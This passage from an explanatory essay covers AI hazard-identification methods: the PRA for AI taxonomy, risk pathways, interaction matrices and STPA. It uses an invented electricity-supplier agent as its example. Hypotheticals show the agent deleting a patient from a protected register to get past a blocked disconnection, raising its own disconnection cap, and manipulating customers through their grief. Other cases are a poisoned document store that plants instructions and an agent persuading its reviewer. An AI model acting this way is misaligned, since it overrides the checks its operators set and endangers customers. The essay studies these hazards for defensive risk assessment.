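4. Imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level, keep everything else as it is, and ask what harm becomes possible. This is called bottleneck analysis.
5. Ask what harm could follow if the system does something well, and then what harm could follow if it does something badly.
6. Write out each hazard as a risk pathway, which is the chain of causes from an aspect of the system to a harm, and estimate how severe and how likely the harm is.
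7. Log the assumptions and the evidence.
8. Decide whether to keep looking here or move on, and write down why.

In the workbook, assessors choose the depth before they describe the system, though they can hardly choose well without knowing what the system is.

In an invented example, an electricity supplier with a million customers wants to use an AI agent for customer service. The agent reads and answers customers' emails, edits their accounts, and can disconnect and reconnect their meters remotely. A developer runs the underlying model on its own servers and charges the supplier to use it.

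### Describing the system and choosing a depth

The supplier's team starts by recording the exact version of the model, how much access the team has to it, and which later versions the assessment should cover, because these details limit what the team can conclude. The team can send requests to the model but can't inspect its weights, so it can't check the model's internal workings. If the developer updates the model every few months, an assessment of today's version alone could be out of date well before the year is over.

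The length of the period changes every probability. A fault that occurs on average once in twenty years has about a 5% chance of occurring within one year and about a 22% chance within five.

The team also writes down what it assumes about the system and its surroundings. Here it records that the agent can't browse the web, that staff check a sample of its decisions every Friday, and that the account system blocks the disconnection of any customer registered as dependent on medical equipment.

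For the depth, Wisakanto and colleagues offer eleven protocols, which they call Assessment Maturity Levels (AMLs).

| Protocol | What assessors scan | What they can add |
|---|---|---|
| AML-008 | Groups of aspects, within a focused range | Nothing |
| AML-010, 020 | Groups of aspects | Interactions (020) |
| AML-110, 111, 120, 121 | Groups, keeping in mind the aspects inside each | Interactions (120, 121) and propagation operators (111, 121) |
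| AML-210, 211, 220, 221 | Every aspect separately | Interactions (220, 221) and propagation operators (211, 221) |

Interactions are hazards that arise from two or more aspects together, and propagation operators are ways a risk spreads or grows. In every code except AML-008, the first digit shows how finely the assessors scan, a 2 in the middle means they also consider interactions, and a 1 at the end means they also consider propagation operators.

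Wisakanto and colleagues recommend AML-120 for a standard assessment. A team that follows it assesses the 10 groups and uses the 61 aspects as reminders, so the team could complete the assessment while considering some aspects only briefly. When a developer says it "went through the taxonomy", it therefore helps to ask which protocol it used. The workbook gives each assessment a code that shows the protocol, such as AML-120-v0.9.1-alpha-T, where T means a team did the work.

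Since the agent can cut off a million homes, suppose that the supplier's team chooses AML-210 and scans every aspect separately.

### Raising one aspect at a time

Often only one missing thing prevents a harm. A burglar may have tools and a van, and lack only the alarm code. In bottleneck analysis, assessors suppose that the aspect they are considering is the missing thing, and ask what would happen if the system had as much of it as is plausible.

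When Wisakanto and colleagues write "plausibly", they mean the highest level that this system could reach, given the resources, settings, modifications and uses within the assessment's scope. The supplier's agent could plausibly be as skilled with software as an excellent engineer who knows the account system, but no more, so the team needn't imagine an agent that can break any code in the world.

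Assessors look for thresholds at which a gradual improvement makes a new kind of harm possible. For example, they might ask how well a system must combine different kinds of reasoning before it can manipulate people in sophisticated ways or deceive them strategically. The tables of nine levels should help assessors find these thresholds.

For impact domains, assessors also consider changes in the world, which can make a system more dangerous even if the system itself does not improve. Under collective psychology and epistemics, which covers how a society forms its beliefs, they ask what a very capable system could do to public knowledge. They also ask what today's system could do if people became worse at checking what they read.

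Keeping everything else fixed is realistic for some aspects but not for others. The supplier could run ten times as many copies of its agent without changing anything else. But capabilities tend to improve together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, gives the example of a model that is good at creating malicious software and therefore probably also good at helping it avoid detection. An assessor who raises one of these abilities and keeps the other fixed is imagining a model that developers are unlikely to build. This does little harm if the assessor uses the exercise to prompt ideas, but it would be a poor forecast of the next model. And the team will only find hazards that need two improvements at once if it also looks at interactions.

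### Doing harm well and doing harm badly

A competence hazard arises when a system succeeds at something people don't want, and an incompetence hazard arises when it fails at something they do want. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors ask about both because AI abilities are so uneven that the same system may plan brilliantly and overlook an obvious side effect. They regard such combinations as a common source of hazards that people miss.

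Ordinary tests are better at catching incompetence than hazards that come from competence. A tester who knows the right answers can count the wrong ones, as measures such as accuracy do. A competence hazard may involve no wrong answers, so a tester has to think of how succeeding at a task could cause harm before looking for it. Wisakanto and colleagues also expect competence to cause larger harms than incompetence.

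The workbook has a table of examples for each, at six levels of severity. For the reasoning group, the mildest competence example is an effective new scam that criminals use a handful of times to steal about $20 million, and the most severe ones include new weapons of mass destruction. The mildest incompetence examples include people relying on a system's outdated or flawed reasoning. In the most severe, leaders rely on the system for geopolitical strategy and end up in a preventable catastrophe because its analysis overlooked other possible outcomes.

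The boundary isn't sharp. If a fraudster writes to the agent in a customer's name and the agent pays the customer's refund into the fraudster's account, it has handled the payment well but done a poor job of checking who asked for it. The team's choice of heading hardly matters for finding hazards, as long as somebody asked both questions.

### A first pass, from tool use

The supplier's team begins with programmatic tool use, a capability in the environment interaction group. At present the agent follows a few routines that the supplier wrote. At the highest plausible level, it would work out for itself how the account system behaves, including any undocumented functions, and combine the system's functions to complete a task. Its permissions, instructions and number of copies stay the same.

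Suppose the instructions include reducing unpaid bills. Customers tend to pay quickly when their power goes off, so a skilful agent would come to favour disconnection. When the account system refuses to disconnect someone on the medical register, the agent looks for a way round, finds that it has permission to edit the register, removes the customer and sends the command again. The team had listed the refusal as a safeguard, but it stops only an agent that gives up at an error message.

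Better tool use would also help people who want to misuse the agent. A man who wants to frighten his former partner could write to the agent in her name and say she is moving out today. An agent that uses tools well would close her account and cut off the power within a minute, whereas a less capable one might get stuck halfway through closing the account, and a member of staff might then ring her.

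The team then asks what the agent could do badly. It could confuse two similar account numbers and disconnect the wrong house. It could read a moving date of 5/6 as 6 May when the customer meant 5 June, and cut off the power a month early. Or it could send a reconnection command, get no reply from the meter, assume the command worked and tell a family that their power is back when it is still off.

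Bottleneck analysis alone would probably have missed these three mistakes, because the assessor raises an aspect to its highest level, and a more skilful agent makes fewer such mistakes. This is a good reason to keep the incompetence question as a separate step.

### A second pass, from speed and scale

The next aspect is speed and scale, which is an affordance. The team resets the agent's skill with tools to its present level and raises the number of copies. Suppose five copies together now handle 500 emails a day. At the highest plausible level, thousands of copies could work through every account within an hour.

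Some of the consequences are just the same errors happening more often. If the agent disconnects the wrong house once in every 10,000 emails, it now does so about every 20 days, but at 20,000 emails a day it would do so twice a day.

Other hazards are new. Imagine that a faulty billing update marks 200,000 customers as having ignored their final warning. Twenty clerks who each process 50 disconnections a day would need 200 working days to cut them all off, and somebody would notice the complaints in the first week. The agent could finish in a morning, so the staff who check its decisions on Friday would be too late to stop it. The clerks' slowness had been protecting customers, but nobody had listed it as a safeguard because it wasn't deliberate.

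The disconnections could also affect people who aren't the supplier's customers. If each home uses about a kilowatt, the grid loses 200 megawatts of demand, and on a small grid a sudden drop of that size could cause wider outages.

The assessor finds two more hazards by asking about competence and incompetence. An intruder who changes one line of the agent's instructions controls every copy, and each will faithfully carry out the order. The copies also share misunderstandings. If the model misreads a new rule about debt, every case can go wrong in the same way, whereas if one clerk in twenty misreads it, only a twentieth of the cases go wrong.

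A team that stopped after the first pass could easily have missed the mass disconnection, because it would have been picturing one skilful agent dealing with one household.

### Writing a risk pathway

A hazard described only as "mass disconnection" is hard to estimate or prevent, so assessors turn each hazard into a risk pathway with six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate these elements with the poisoned document store, in which an attacker plants hidden instructions for an AI assistant to find. The last column applies the elements to the agent that edits the medical register.

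| Element | Poisoned document store | Electricity agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | Autonomous data management | Programmatic tool use |
| Hazard next to the source | An attacker can plant a document with hidden instructions | The agent can remove a protected customer from the register |
| Intermediate steps | The assistant adds the document to its store | The account system accepts the second command and the meter switches off |
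| Propagation operator | The assistant retrieves the document during a routine question and acts on it | Compounding: the harm needs a second problem, such as a flat backup battery |
| Hazard next to the harm | The assistant forwards confidential data to an outsider | A home ventilator loses power |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security | Individuals' biological processes and homeostasis |

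The harm, such as the patient's death, falls within the terminal aspect. A pathway can have several intermediate steps and operators, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect more of them when the harm spreads slowly through society.

The fourth element is the least clear. In their own example, Wisakanto and colleagues fill it with another event, the retrieval of the document, instead of one of the 26 operators on their list. Two teams could reasonably disagree about whether something is a step or an operator. But a team can still get most of the benefit by writing down the events in order and asking what has to happen between each one and the next.

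Writing the events in order also helps the team see where they could be interrupted. The supplier could remove the agent's permission to edit the register, have a person approve every removal, or give patients better batteries. Removing the permission is probably the cheapest option, and the team might have missed it if they had written only "harm to vulnerable customers".

Assessors can build a pathway in either direction. In forward chaining, they start with a source aspect and ask what could happen next, as in an event tree. In backward chaining, they start with a harm and ask what must have happened before it, as in a fault tree. For example, Wisakanto and colleagues start with mass manipulation of the public, trace it back to a system that models human psychology well, and trace that to sophisticated reasoning combined with knowledge of human behaviour.

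An assessor who chains forward from the system's most impressive abilities can work through many steps without finding a harm to anyone. Chaining backward starts from a definite harm, often one that has already happened from other causes, but the assessor may trace it to a cause that the system could never supply. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the project's home page, says that the full pathway between the two ends is often unknowable. Working from both ends is still useful because a team can recognise a plausible hazard despite a gap in the pathway and investigate the gap later.

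### A third pass, backward from an injury

In its third pass, the team considers bodily structure, an impact domain that covers physical injury. It imagines an injured person and asks how an electricity supplier could have contributed to the injury. It finds three answers fairly quickly: the power was on when somebody thought it was off, the power was off when somebody needed it, or dangerous equipment went unrepaired.

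The first answer points to a hazard that the team did not find in either earlier pass. A customer asks the supplier to disconnect the meter on Tuesday so that an electrician can rewire the kitchen. That morning, another copy of the agent is answering a question about a payment and finds that the customer has no power despite owing nothing, so it restores the supply while the electrician is holding a wire. Electricians normally isolate and test a circuit before touching it, so the accident also requires a human mistake, and the team should account for this when it estimates the likelihood. A meter that restores power only after somebody at home presses a button would also interrupt this sequence of events.

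Tracing this accident back also leads the team to episodic knowledge, an aspect it hasn't scanned yet. Episodic knowledge is what a system knows about particular events, and the second copy of the agent didn't know why the power was off.

The second answer leads the team to falls on dark stairs, fires from candles, and the ventilator failure it had already identified. Working backward also reveals another way the ventilator could lose power. A mother writes a long email about her bill and mentions in the middle that her son has come home from hospital with a breathing machine. The agent answers the question about the bill but never adds the family to the medical register. Months later, the account system allows a disconnection because it has no record that anyone in the house is ill.

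The third answer leads to an email saying that the bill is too high and that the meter has started to buzz and smells of burning. The agent explains the bill and closes the case. Here the danger arises because the agent doesn't cut off the power or send someone.

In the forward passes, the team mostly thought about wrongful disconnections, since disconnection is the agent's most alarming capability, but most of the new hazards involve restoring power or doing nothing. That gives some reason to scan the impact domains even after a thorough look at the capabilities. However, the example is invented, and a good brainstorm might have found the same hazards. The team still has 58 aspects to consider.

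### How the estimates steer the search

The severity and likelihood estimates in step 6 also affect where assessors look. Assessors place each harm in one of six severity bands, which run from at least one death to at least 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other kinds of damage. They also choose a likelihood band (most span a factor of ten), and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The table weights extreme harms heavily: a global catastrophe with a chance between one in ten million and one in a million gets a 6, while a harm in the mildest band gets a 4 even if it is almost certain. The final report card shows only the highest risk level in each group of aspects, though the smaller harms remain in the log. Once the supplier's team has found the mass disconnection, adding a dozen single-house errors under the same group won't change that group's score, so a team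 short of time has good reason to look for the worst case and leave the smaller ones.

### What to write down, and when to stop

For each pathway, assessors record the aspect it starts from, the main steps, the assumptions and their justification, the quality of the evidence, and how much the estimates would change if an important assumption were wrong. They also note their own possible biases. In the supplier's case, the log would link the assumption that the account system protects people on the medical register to the finding that the agent can edit the register. A reviewer could then see that several reassuring estimates depend on whether the agent has that one permission.

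The assessor records evidence from other tests in the same log. Wisakanto and colleagues imagine testers who get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts. An assessor should treat this figure as partial evidence of an attacker's chance of success, not as the chance itself, because real attackers may have more time or worse tools than the testers. The assessor considers how similar the test was to the step in the pathway and records the reasoning.

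The procedure is much less definite about when to stop. Wisakanto and colleagues say that what counts as enough depends on the aspect, the context and the information available, and they have assessors write down why they moved on. A written reason helps because a reviewer can challenge it. But a team that found two hazards under tool use and a team that found twenty could both follow the procedure and write that they had covered the main threats.

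Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no objective criteria for judging whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is incomplete even in computer security, which has established catalogues of attacks, and it is worse for loss of control over AI, which has no historical cases. They suggest that many current risk estimates are in effect lower bounds. Such an estimate can help a supplier decide which safeguard to build first, but it can't show that the total risk is below a limit.

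The vague stopping rule matters more because of the order in which assessors work. They can't analyse every pathway, so Wisakanto and colleagues have them begin with those that seem most severe, guided by the literature and prominent threat models. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it puts the well-known threats first under each heading. The less obvious hazards, which are the main reason for scanning, are likely to come later, so a team that stops early may finish with much the same list it would have written without a taxonomy.

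### Why they chose breadth over depth

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that assessors can rarely cover a whole field of hazards and also study each one closely. They choose breadth, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

This seems right for finding hazards, because somebody can return to a hazard the team analysed too briefly, but not to one it never listed.

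Greater depth can also be less useful than an assessor expects. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data justify very detailed risk models. A detailed model needs many estimates, and when those estimates are poor, the detail can make the result look more accurate than it is.

Breadth is harder to defend when the assessors also estimate the risk, as they do here. The danger to the electrician depends almost entirely on whether the meters can restore power without anyone pressing a button. A team that spends ten minutes on the pathway may guess, and the guess will affect the final risk level as much as a fact would. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that favours depth instead. Its users select a few representative scenarios, break each into steps, and have experts estimate how much an AI model changes each step. The supplier could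 learn far more about a particular fraud this way, but nothing about the burning meter unless somebody had already thought of it. A natural way to combine the two approaches is to scan broadly first and then study the worst pathways closely.

The deeper AML protocols mostly add finer headings and more combinations, so a team that moves from AML-120 to AML-221 considers many more things without necessarily studying any one pathway more closely. To study pathways more closely, assessors can use other techniques, such as detailed fault trees or models of how several pathways depend on each other, but the choice of protocol doesn't determine how much they use these techniques.

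### What it costs, and whether anyone has used it

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an assessment takes substantial resources, and that the deeper protocols may be impractical for urgent decisions or small organisations. They don't say how many hours an assessment takes. If the supplier's team has four people and they spend an hour together on each of the 61 aspects, the work will take 244 person-hours, or about six weeks for one person. Spending an hour on each of the 10 groups instead would take 40 person-hours. Considering interactions, doing research and resolving disagreements would add to these figures.

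Expertise may limit the supplier more than time does. It needs people who understand AI agents, metering, fraud, debt collection and home medical equipment, and recognizing hazards such as the electrician's accident requires knowledge of more than one of these fields. Jackson and colleagues report that people who know both a risk area and AI well are rare. Access is also a problem because the supplier can't examine a model that runs on somebody else's servers.

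The team will also have to repeat some of the work. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists the speed of AI progress among the framework's weaknesses, because it can quickly make an assessment outdated. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what should trigger a new assessment, such as a major model update or a newly discovered exploit, and making a named person responsible for starting it. For the supplier, giving the agent a new permission would be an obvious trigger.

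There is no estimate of how long it takes to learn PRA for AI, but another structured method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), gives a rough comparison. In STPA, safety engineers map who or what controls each part of a system and ask how each control action could become unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that someone who already works in system safety can learn the method within a few weeks. Analysts then have to gather details from people who know the system well, but they can often reuse parts of the first analysis in later ones. The paper recommends that AI companies with no structured method begin with a narrow trial to find out what resources STPA requires and what it adds. The same advice would suit PRA for AI.

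The workbook is also unfinished. PRA for AI released two alpha (early test) versions, in October and November 2024, and planned to add the level tables and a detailed case study of a model. No later version seems to have appeared by December 2026, although one was due in June 2025. Apparently no one has published a complete assessment of a real system either, so outsiders can't see how many hazards a team finds under a typical aspect, how long that takes, or what reasons assessors give for moving on.

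Instead, there is expert opinion about the design. Reviewers from established fields of risk assessment told Wisakanto and colleagues that they liked how the method breaks down complex scenarios, records uncertainty, and analyzes pathways in both directions. They thought that working in both directions might help people overcome biases that stop them from considering new kinds of failure. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start, and for more detailed guidance on particular aspects. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues called the method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote their paper, which cites no completed assessment in its description of the method.

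## How are hazards found that arise only from combinations?

In bottleneck analysis, assessors raise one aspect at a time, so they find a hazard only if the system already has everything else the hazard requires.

Suppose the electricity supplier tries to prevent a mass disconnection by capping the agent at 500 disconnections a day. The agent could still cause one if it realised that a higher cap would reduce unpaid bills faster and had permission to change the cap. Say that realising this requires level 6 reasoning and changing the cap requires level 3 access, and that the agent currently has level 5 reasoning and level 2 access.

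| What the assessor imagines | Reasoning (6 needed) | Access (3 needed) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent as it is | 5 | 2 | Nothing |
| Much better reasoning | 8 | 2 | The agent sees that a higher cap would help but can't change it |
| Much wider access | 5 | 7 | The agent could change the cap but doesn't think of it |
| Both slightly higher | 6 | 3 | The agent raises the cap and disconnects thousands of homes |

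A small increase in both aspects creates the hazard, but even a large increase in only one doesn't reveal it. Small increases in both are quite likely within a year. For example, the developer might release a slightly better model in spring, and the supplier's IT department might widen the agent's permissions in autumn. Each could check its own change and find it harmless.

How hard a hazard is to find depends on how many of its necessary conditions the system lacks, not on how many there are in total. If the agent already reasoned at level 6, the assessor would find the hazard by raising only the agent's access. A hazard with five conditions is equally easy to find if the system already meets four of them.

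### The aspect interaction matrix

To find hazards that arise from combinations, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors consider aspects in pairs and ask whether the two together could enable a risk that neither could cause alone, amplify an existing risk, or change a risk into a different kind.

The agent that raises its own cap is an example of enabling. An example of amplifying is that the agent sometimes disconnects the wrong house, which becomes much more harmful when thousands of copies do the same. Transforming can turn annoyance into manipulation. An agent that annoys customers with payment reminders could manipulate them if it also remembers what they have told it and judges their moods well. For example, it could mention a recent bereavement when a customer is most likely to give in and pay.

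The workbook includes a template for this, the aspect interaction matrix, in which assessors track the pairs of aspects they have checked. They take one aspect and consider it with each of the others. When they find a meaningful interaction, they log it as a new scenario and explain how the interaction works. The report card shows these results in a separate column, so readers can see whether a high risk level came from one aspect or from a pair.

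The work grows quickly with the number of categories, because *n* categories form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples.

| | Number | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| Aspects | 61 | 1,830 | 35,990 |

A team that spent ten minutes on each combination could consider the 45 pairs of groups in a day. The 1,830 pairs of aspects would take nearly eight weeks, and the triples of aspects about three years.

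The team could reasonably skip many of the 1,830 pairs of aspects. Of these, 774 join a source aspect to an impact domain, a connection assessors already make when they trace a risk pathway. Another 153 join two impact domains. That leaves 903 pairs of source aspects, which would still take almost four weeks.

Pairing groups instead of individual aspects, as in the recommended AML-120 protocol, takes much less work but is much coarser. For example, the single pair of reasoning and operational affordance covers 48 pairs of aspects. This method also misses the 161 pairs of aspects that lie within one group. Knowledge of software engineering and knowledge of critical systems, for instance, both belong to the high-risk knowledge group. A system that is strong in both could help someone attack the software that runs a power station, but assessors would not find that combination by pairing different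 groups. They can include such combinations by also pairing each group with itself.

Some hazards arise only when three aspects combine. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI with advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. Such an AI could plan a sophisticated attack that would be impossible with only two of the three. They recommend looking for such combinations among known and imagined threats instead of checking every possible set of three.

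This is understandable, since most of the 35,990 triples would probably lead nowhere. Few assessors would learn much from considering multilinguality, sensor understanding and moral reasoning together, for example. But it means that assessors rely again on catalogues and brainstorming to find the hazards that people are least likely to have met or imagined. As a compromise, assessors could keep the 20 most worrying pairs and consider what each remaining aspect would add to each pair, which gives at most 1,180 triples. This would still miss a hazardous triple if each of its pairs looked harmless. Language models might be able to search many more combinations than people can.

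### How many factors usually combine

How much assessors miss by checking only pairs of factors depends on how many factors hazards typically involve. Software testers face a similar question. A device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations of settings, too many to test.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger real software failures. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies.

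| Software | How many conditions the failures needed |
|---|---|
| NASA data system | One condition triggered 67%, up to two triggered 93%, and up to three triggered 98% |
| Medical devices | Tests of every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws behind 109 recalls; the most complex needed four conditions |
| Early versions of the Mozilla browser and Apache server | One or two conditions triggered more than 70%; none needed more than six |

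*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example of a failure that occurred only when an altitude setting was at zero and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. A tester who varied either setting alone could have missed it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the interaction rule. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, and three or more cause progressively fewer. NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, updated in June 2025, reports that nobody has since found a failure that takes more than six factors to trigger. Kuhn nevertheless described the evidence from six studies as "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

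These findings are encouraging for anyone scanning pairs. In the NASA system, pairs accounted for about four-fifths of the failures that needed more than one condition. Results were less encouraging for the closest case to modern AI, the Remote Agent, a program that planned a NASA spacecraft's operations without human intervention. Tests of every pair of inputs detected more than 80% of two kinds of bug in its planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface. The testers did not investigate how many conditions the remaining bugs needed.

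The numbers may not carry over to hazards from general-purpose AI. An input setting has a definite value, whereas an aspect such as autonomy covers many conditions. The hazard from the agent that raises its cap involves two aspects, but it also requires an instruction to reduce unpaid bills, a backlog of debtors, and nobody watching the setting. It's unclear whether to count two factors or five.

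The studies also cover only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Of 342 medical device recalls, 233 didn't contain enough information to count the conditions. A failure that needs ten conditions would be rare and hard to reproduce, so it would be especially likely to go uncounted.

Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing combinations of values may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and the danger can depend on their order. In the electrician's accident, for example, restoring the power would have been harmless an hour later.

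Software testers can also cover combinations with far less work than assessors can, because each test includes many pairs. The device with 20 inputs has 19,000 pairs of values, but one tool covers them all in 180 tests. An assessor could likewise imagine a system with every aspect at its highest level, which would include every pair. But the assessor would still have to think of each harm, whereas a faulty program may crash or return a wrong answer during a test.

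The software evidence therefore supports examining pairs of aspects as well as single ones, but it doesn't show that assessors can safely stop at pairs. Even if only 2% of AI hazards required a combination of more than three factors, those few could account for most of the risk if they were the most severe.

### How a small harm grows

A hazard can also combine with its surroundings. Wisakanto and colleagues provide 26 propagation operators as prompts for considering these combinations. An assessor applies an operator to a hazard or a finished pathway and asks whether the harm could spread or change in that way. Six of the operators are shown here with invented examples from the electricity supplier.

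| Operator | How the harm grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Small harms add up over time | Slightly wrong bills push poor families into debt |
| Accrual | An unlikely event becomes likely over a longer period | A fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day has a 31% chance of occurring within a year |
| Correlation | Many copies or users make the same decision | Every copy misreads the same rule about debt |
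| Skew | Errors fall mainly on one group | The agent misunderstands customers who write in a second language |
| Entrainment | People come to depend on the system | The supplier dismisses the clerks who could have replaced the agent |
| External opacity of use | Outsiders can't see how people use the system | The regulator doesn't know that an agent makes the decisions |

Wisakanto and colleagues use the example of an AI system that makes biased diagnoses to show how operators can follow one another. The system's diagnoses are biased (skew), and the effects build up as doctors use it on more patients (accrual). Other healthcare providers adopt similar models, so the same group of patients is at a disadvantage in many places (correlation). Medical practices then adapt to rely on these systems (entrainment), and eventually the health of vulnerable populations suffers.

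The system doesn't become more capable in this example. Suppose its bias causes one extra missed diagnosis a month at each hospital. Doctors at a single hospital might not notice a pattern for years, but 500 hospitals together would miss an extra 6,000 diagnoses a year. A patient who went elsewhere for a second opinion could get the same wrong answer from a similar model. An assessor who studied the system at one hospital could easily judge the harm to be minor.

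The list of operators is less orderly than the example suggests, because it mixes different aspects of harm. Accumulation and correlation describe how harm grows, malfunction and targeted misuse describe how it starts, and "economic effect" mostly describes where it ends up. Some operators are also hard to tell apart. In the medical example, Wisakanto and colleagues use "accrual" for small harms that add up, although their table calls this accumulation.

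Assessors can't try every sequence either, since 26 operators form 358,800 sequences of four different operators. It seems more realistic to take each serious pathway and ask only about the few operators that fit. Even then, the estimates are uncertain. Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely mainly on structured expert judgement for the steps that pass through society, because data on such distant effects are often unavailable.

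### Searching a diagram of who controls what

Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) look for combinations in a diagram of who controls what, instead of starting from a list of the system's properties.

They work in four stages. First, they list the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, with arrows for commands in one direction and feedback in the other. As *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains, a controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation, and can itself be controlled by another controller. In the supplier's diagram, managers set rules for the agent, staff can suspend it, the agent sends commands to the account system, and the account system operates the meters.

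Third, the analysts consider four ways in which each command, or control action, could be unsafe.

| How the action could be unsafe | The agent restores a home's power | Staff suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | A family that has paid stays without power | A mass disconnection continues |
| It happens and causes a hazard | Power returns while an electrician is holding a wire | Nobody reads an email about a burning meter |
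| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Power returns hours after a ventilator's battery runs out | Staff act on Friday, after 200,000 disconnections |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A temporary reconnection ends before a cold night | The agent stays off for a week and urgent emails pile up |

Fourth, they work out why each unsafe action might happen. The electrician's accident appears in the second row of the table, whereas the team scanning aspects found it only on its third pass. This example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works better, because anyone who already knows about the accident will find it easily this way.

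The fourth stage explains the accident well. The copy that restores the power assumes that somebody cut it off by mistake, which would usually be right, and the meter carries out the agent's command. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes more generally that an unsafe action can follow even when every component in a control loop works properly. Classical probabilistic risk assessment is less suited to such cases because it depends on analysts being able to largely specify in advance how a system could fail, as Jackson and colleagues note.

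The number of questions also grows more slowly. With 40 control actions, analysts have 160 questions to consider, while 40 aspects would form 780 pairs. But this doesn't remove the problem of combinations. *From Silos to Systems* lists five parts in a full description of an unsafe action: the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context, and the hazard it leads to. The context can be almost anything, and analysts have to come up with it themselves. The method prompts them to ask when restoring power would be dangerous, but they still have to think of the electrician.

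### What STPA has found in frontier AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside an AI company. Mylius started with 18 hazards from earlier threat modelling, focused on one, and worked out how four unsafe control actions could occur.

The causes were very different. Commercial pressure could delay a shutdown, and security staff might lack the authority to insist on one. The agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve its work. A command to reset the agent's memory might fail because of a bug, with no check that the reset had worked.

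An assessor using the PRA for AI taxonomy might find the persuaded reviewer under psychosocial navigation. But none of the 61 aspects directly prompts the assessor to ask whether staff have the authority to stop a system, or whether they would find out if a command failed. These questions concern relationships between people and machines, which a control diagram shows but a list of the system's properties mostly omits.

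This is modest evidence for STPA. As Mylius acknowledges, the safety case sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so it isn't surprising that a closer look found more. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could identify these causes, and didn't test another method on the same case. The analysis also used a published description instead of information from inside a company. Mylius also cites a pilot of STPA outside AI, in which two engineers at Google worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They identified defects, and finding these at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

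*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to loss of control over AI. One hazard it describes arises when a model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards can handle. It proposes that the system detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The hazard closely resembles the failure of the supplier's cap, which worked until the agent became slightly better at reasoning and gained slightly more access. But analysts still need another way to find out what the model can do, because a control diagram doesn't show it.

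### What a category list finds that STPA does not

STPA analysts have to supply the losses and hazards themselves in the first stage. If none of them thinks of damage to soil, they won't look for commands that could cause it. Assessors who scan the biosphere entries in the PRA for AI taxonomy will at least consider the possibility.

Drawing the diagram also requires a fairly specific deployment. The supplier can draw it because it knows who reads the emails and which system operates the meters. The developer of the underlying model would need a different diagram for each customer, but it can still scan the model's capabilities and knowledge before it has any customers.

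Analysts can also miss harms that no single controller can see. In the medical example, each hospital might have a sound diagram in which a doctor can overrule the model. The correlated errors would show up only in a larger diagram that included all the hospitals and their regulator, which analysts may not think to draw until they already suspect the problem. Applying the correlation operator directly prompts an assessor to consider such errors.

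The two methods work well in sequence for a company like the supplier, which could take its losses and hazards from the taxonomy and then study its own deployment with STPA. Mylius likewise suggests using STPA to check the coverage of existing safety cases. The sequence is less useful to a developer that releases a model's weights, because the developer has almost no control actions left to analyse once people have downloaded them. It has to find most of the hazards by considering what the model can do and who might use it.

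## How do regulators and AI developers use taxonomies to identify risks?

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to look for some of these hazards. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. To help them comply, the European Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) in July 2025. The Code describes the steps that a provider (a company that puts such a model on the EU market) should follow, though following them isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

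By default, the duty applies to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting had only about 5 to 15 providers in mind, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter covers models, not the systems that customers build with them. In the electricity example, the duty would fall on the model's developer, not the supplier, but the developer would have to consider the software that customers could foreseeably connect to the model.

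### From a list to scenarios

The Code combines the two ways of searching. The provider builds a list of risks under Measure 2.1, following the first four steps below, and writes scenarios under Measure 2.2.

1. List the risks that the model could create and that might be systemic, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
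2. Analyse the nature and the sources of each risk.
3. Use that analysis to decide which risks are systemic and stem from the model.
4. Add four specified risks, whatever the first three steps found.
5. Write scenarios of how each risk on the list could come about.

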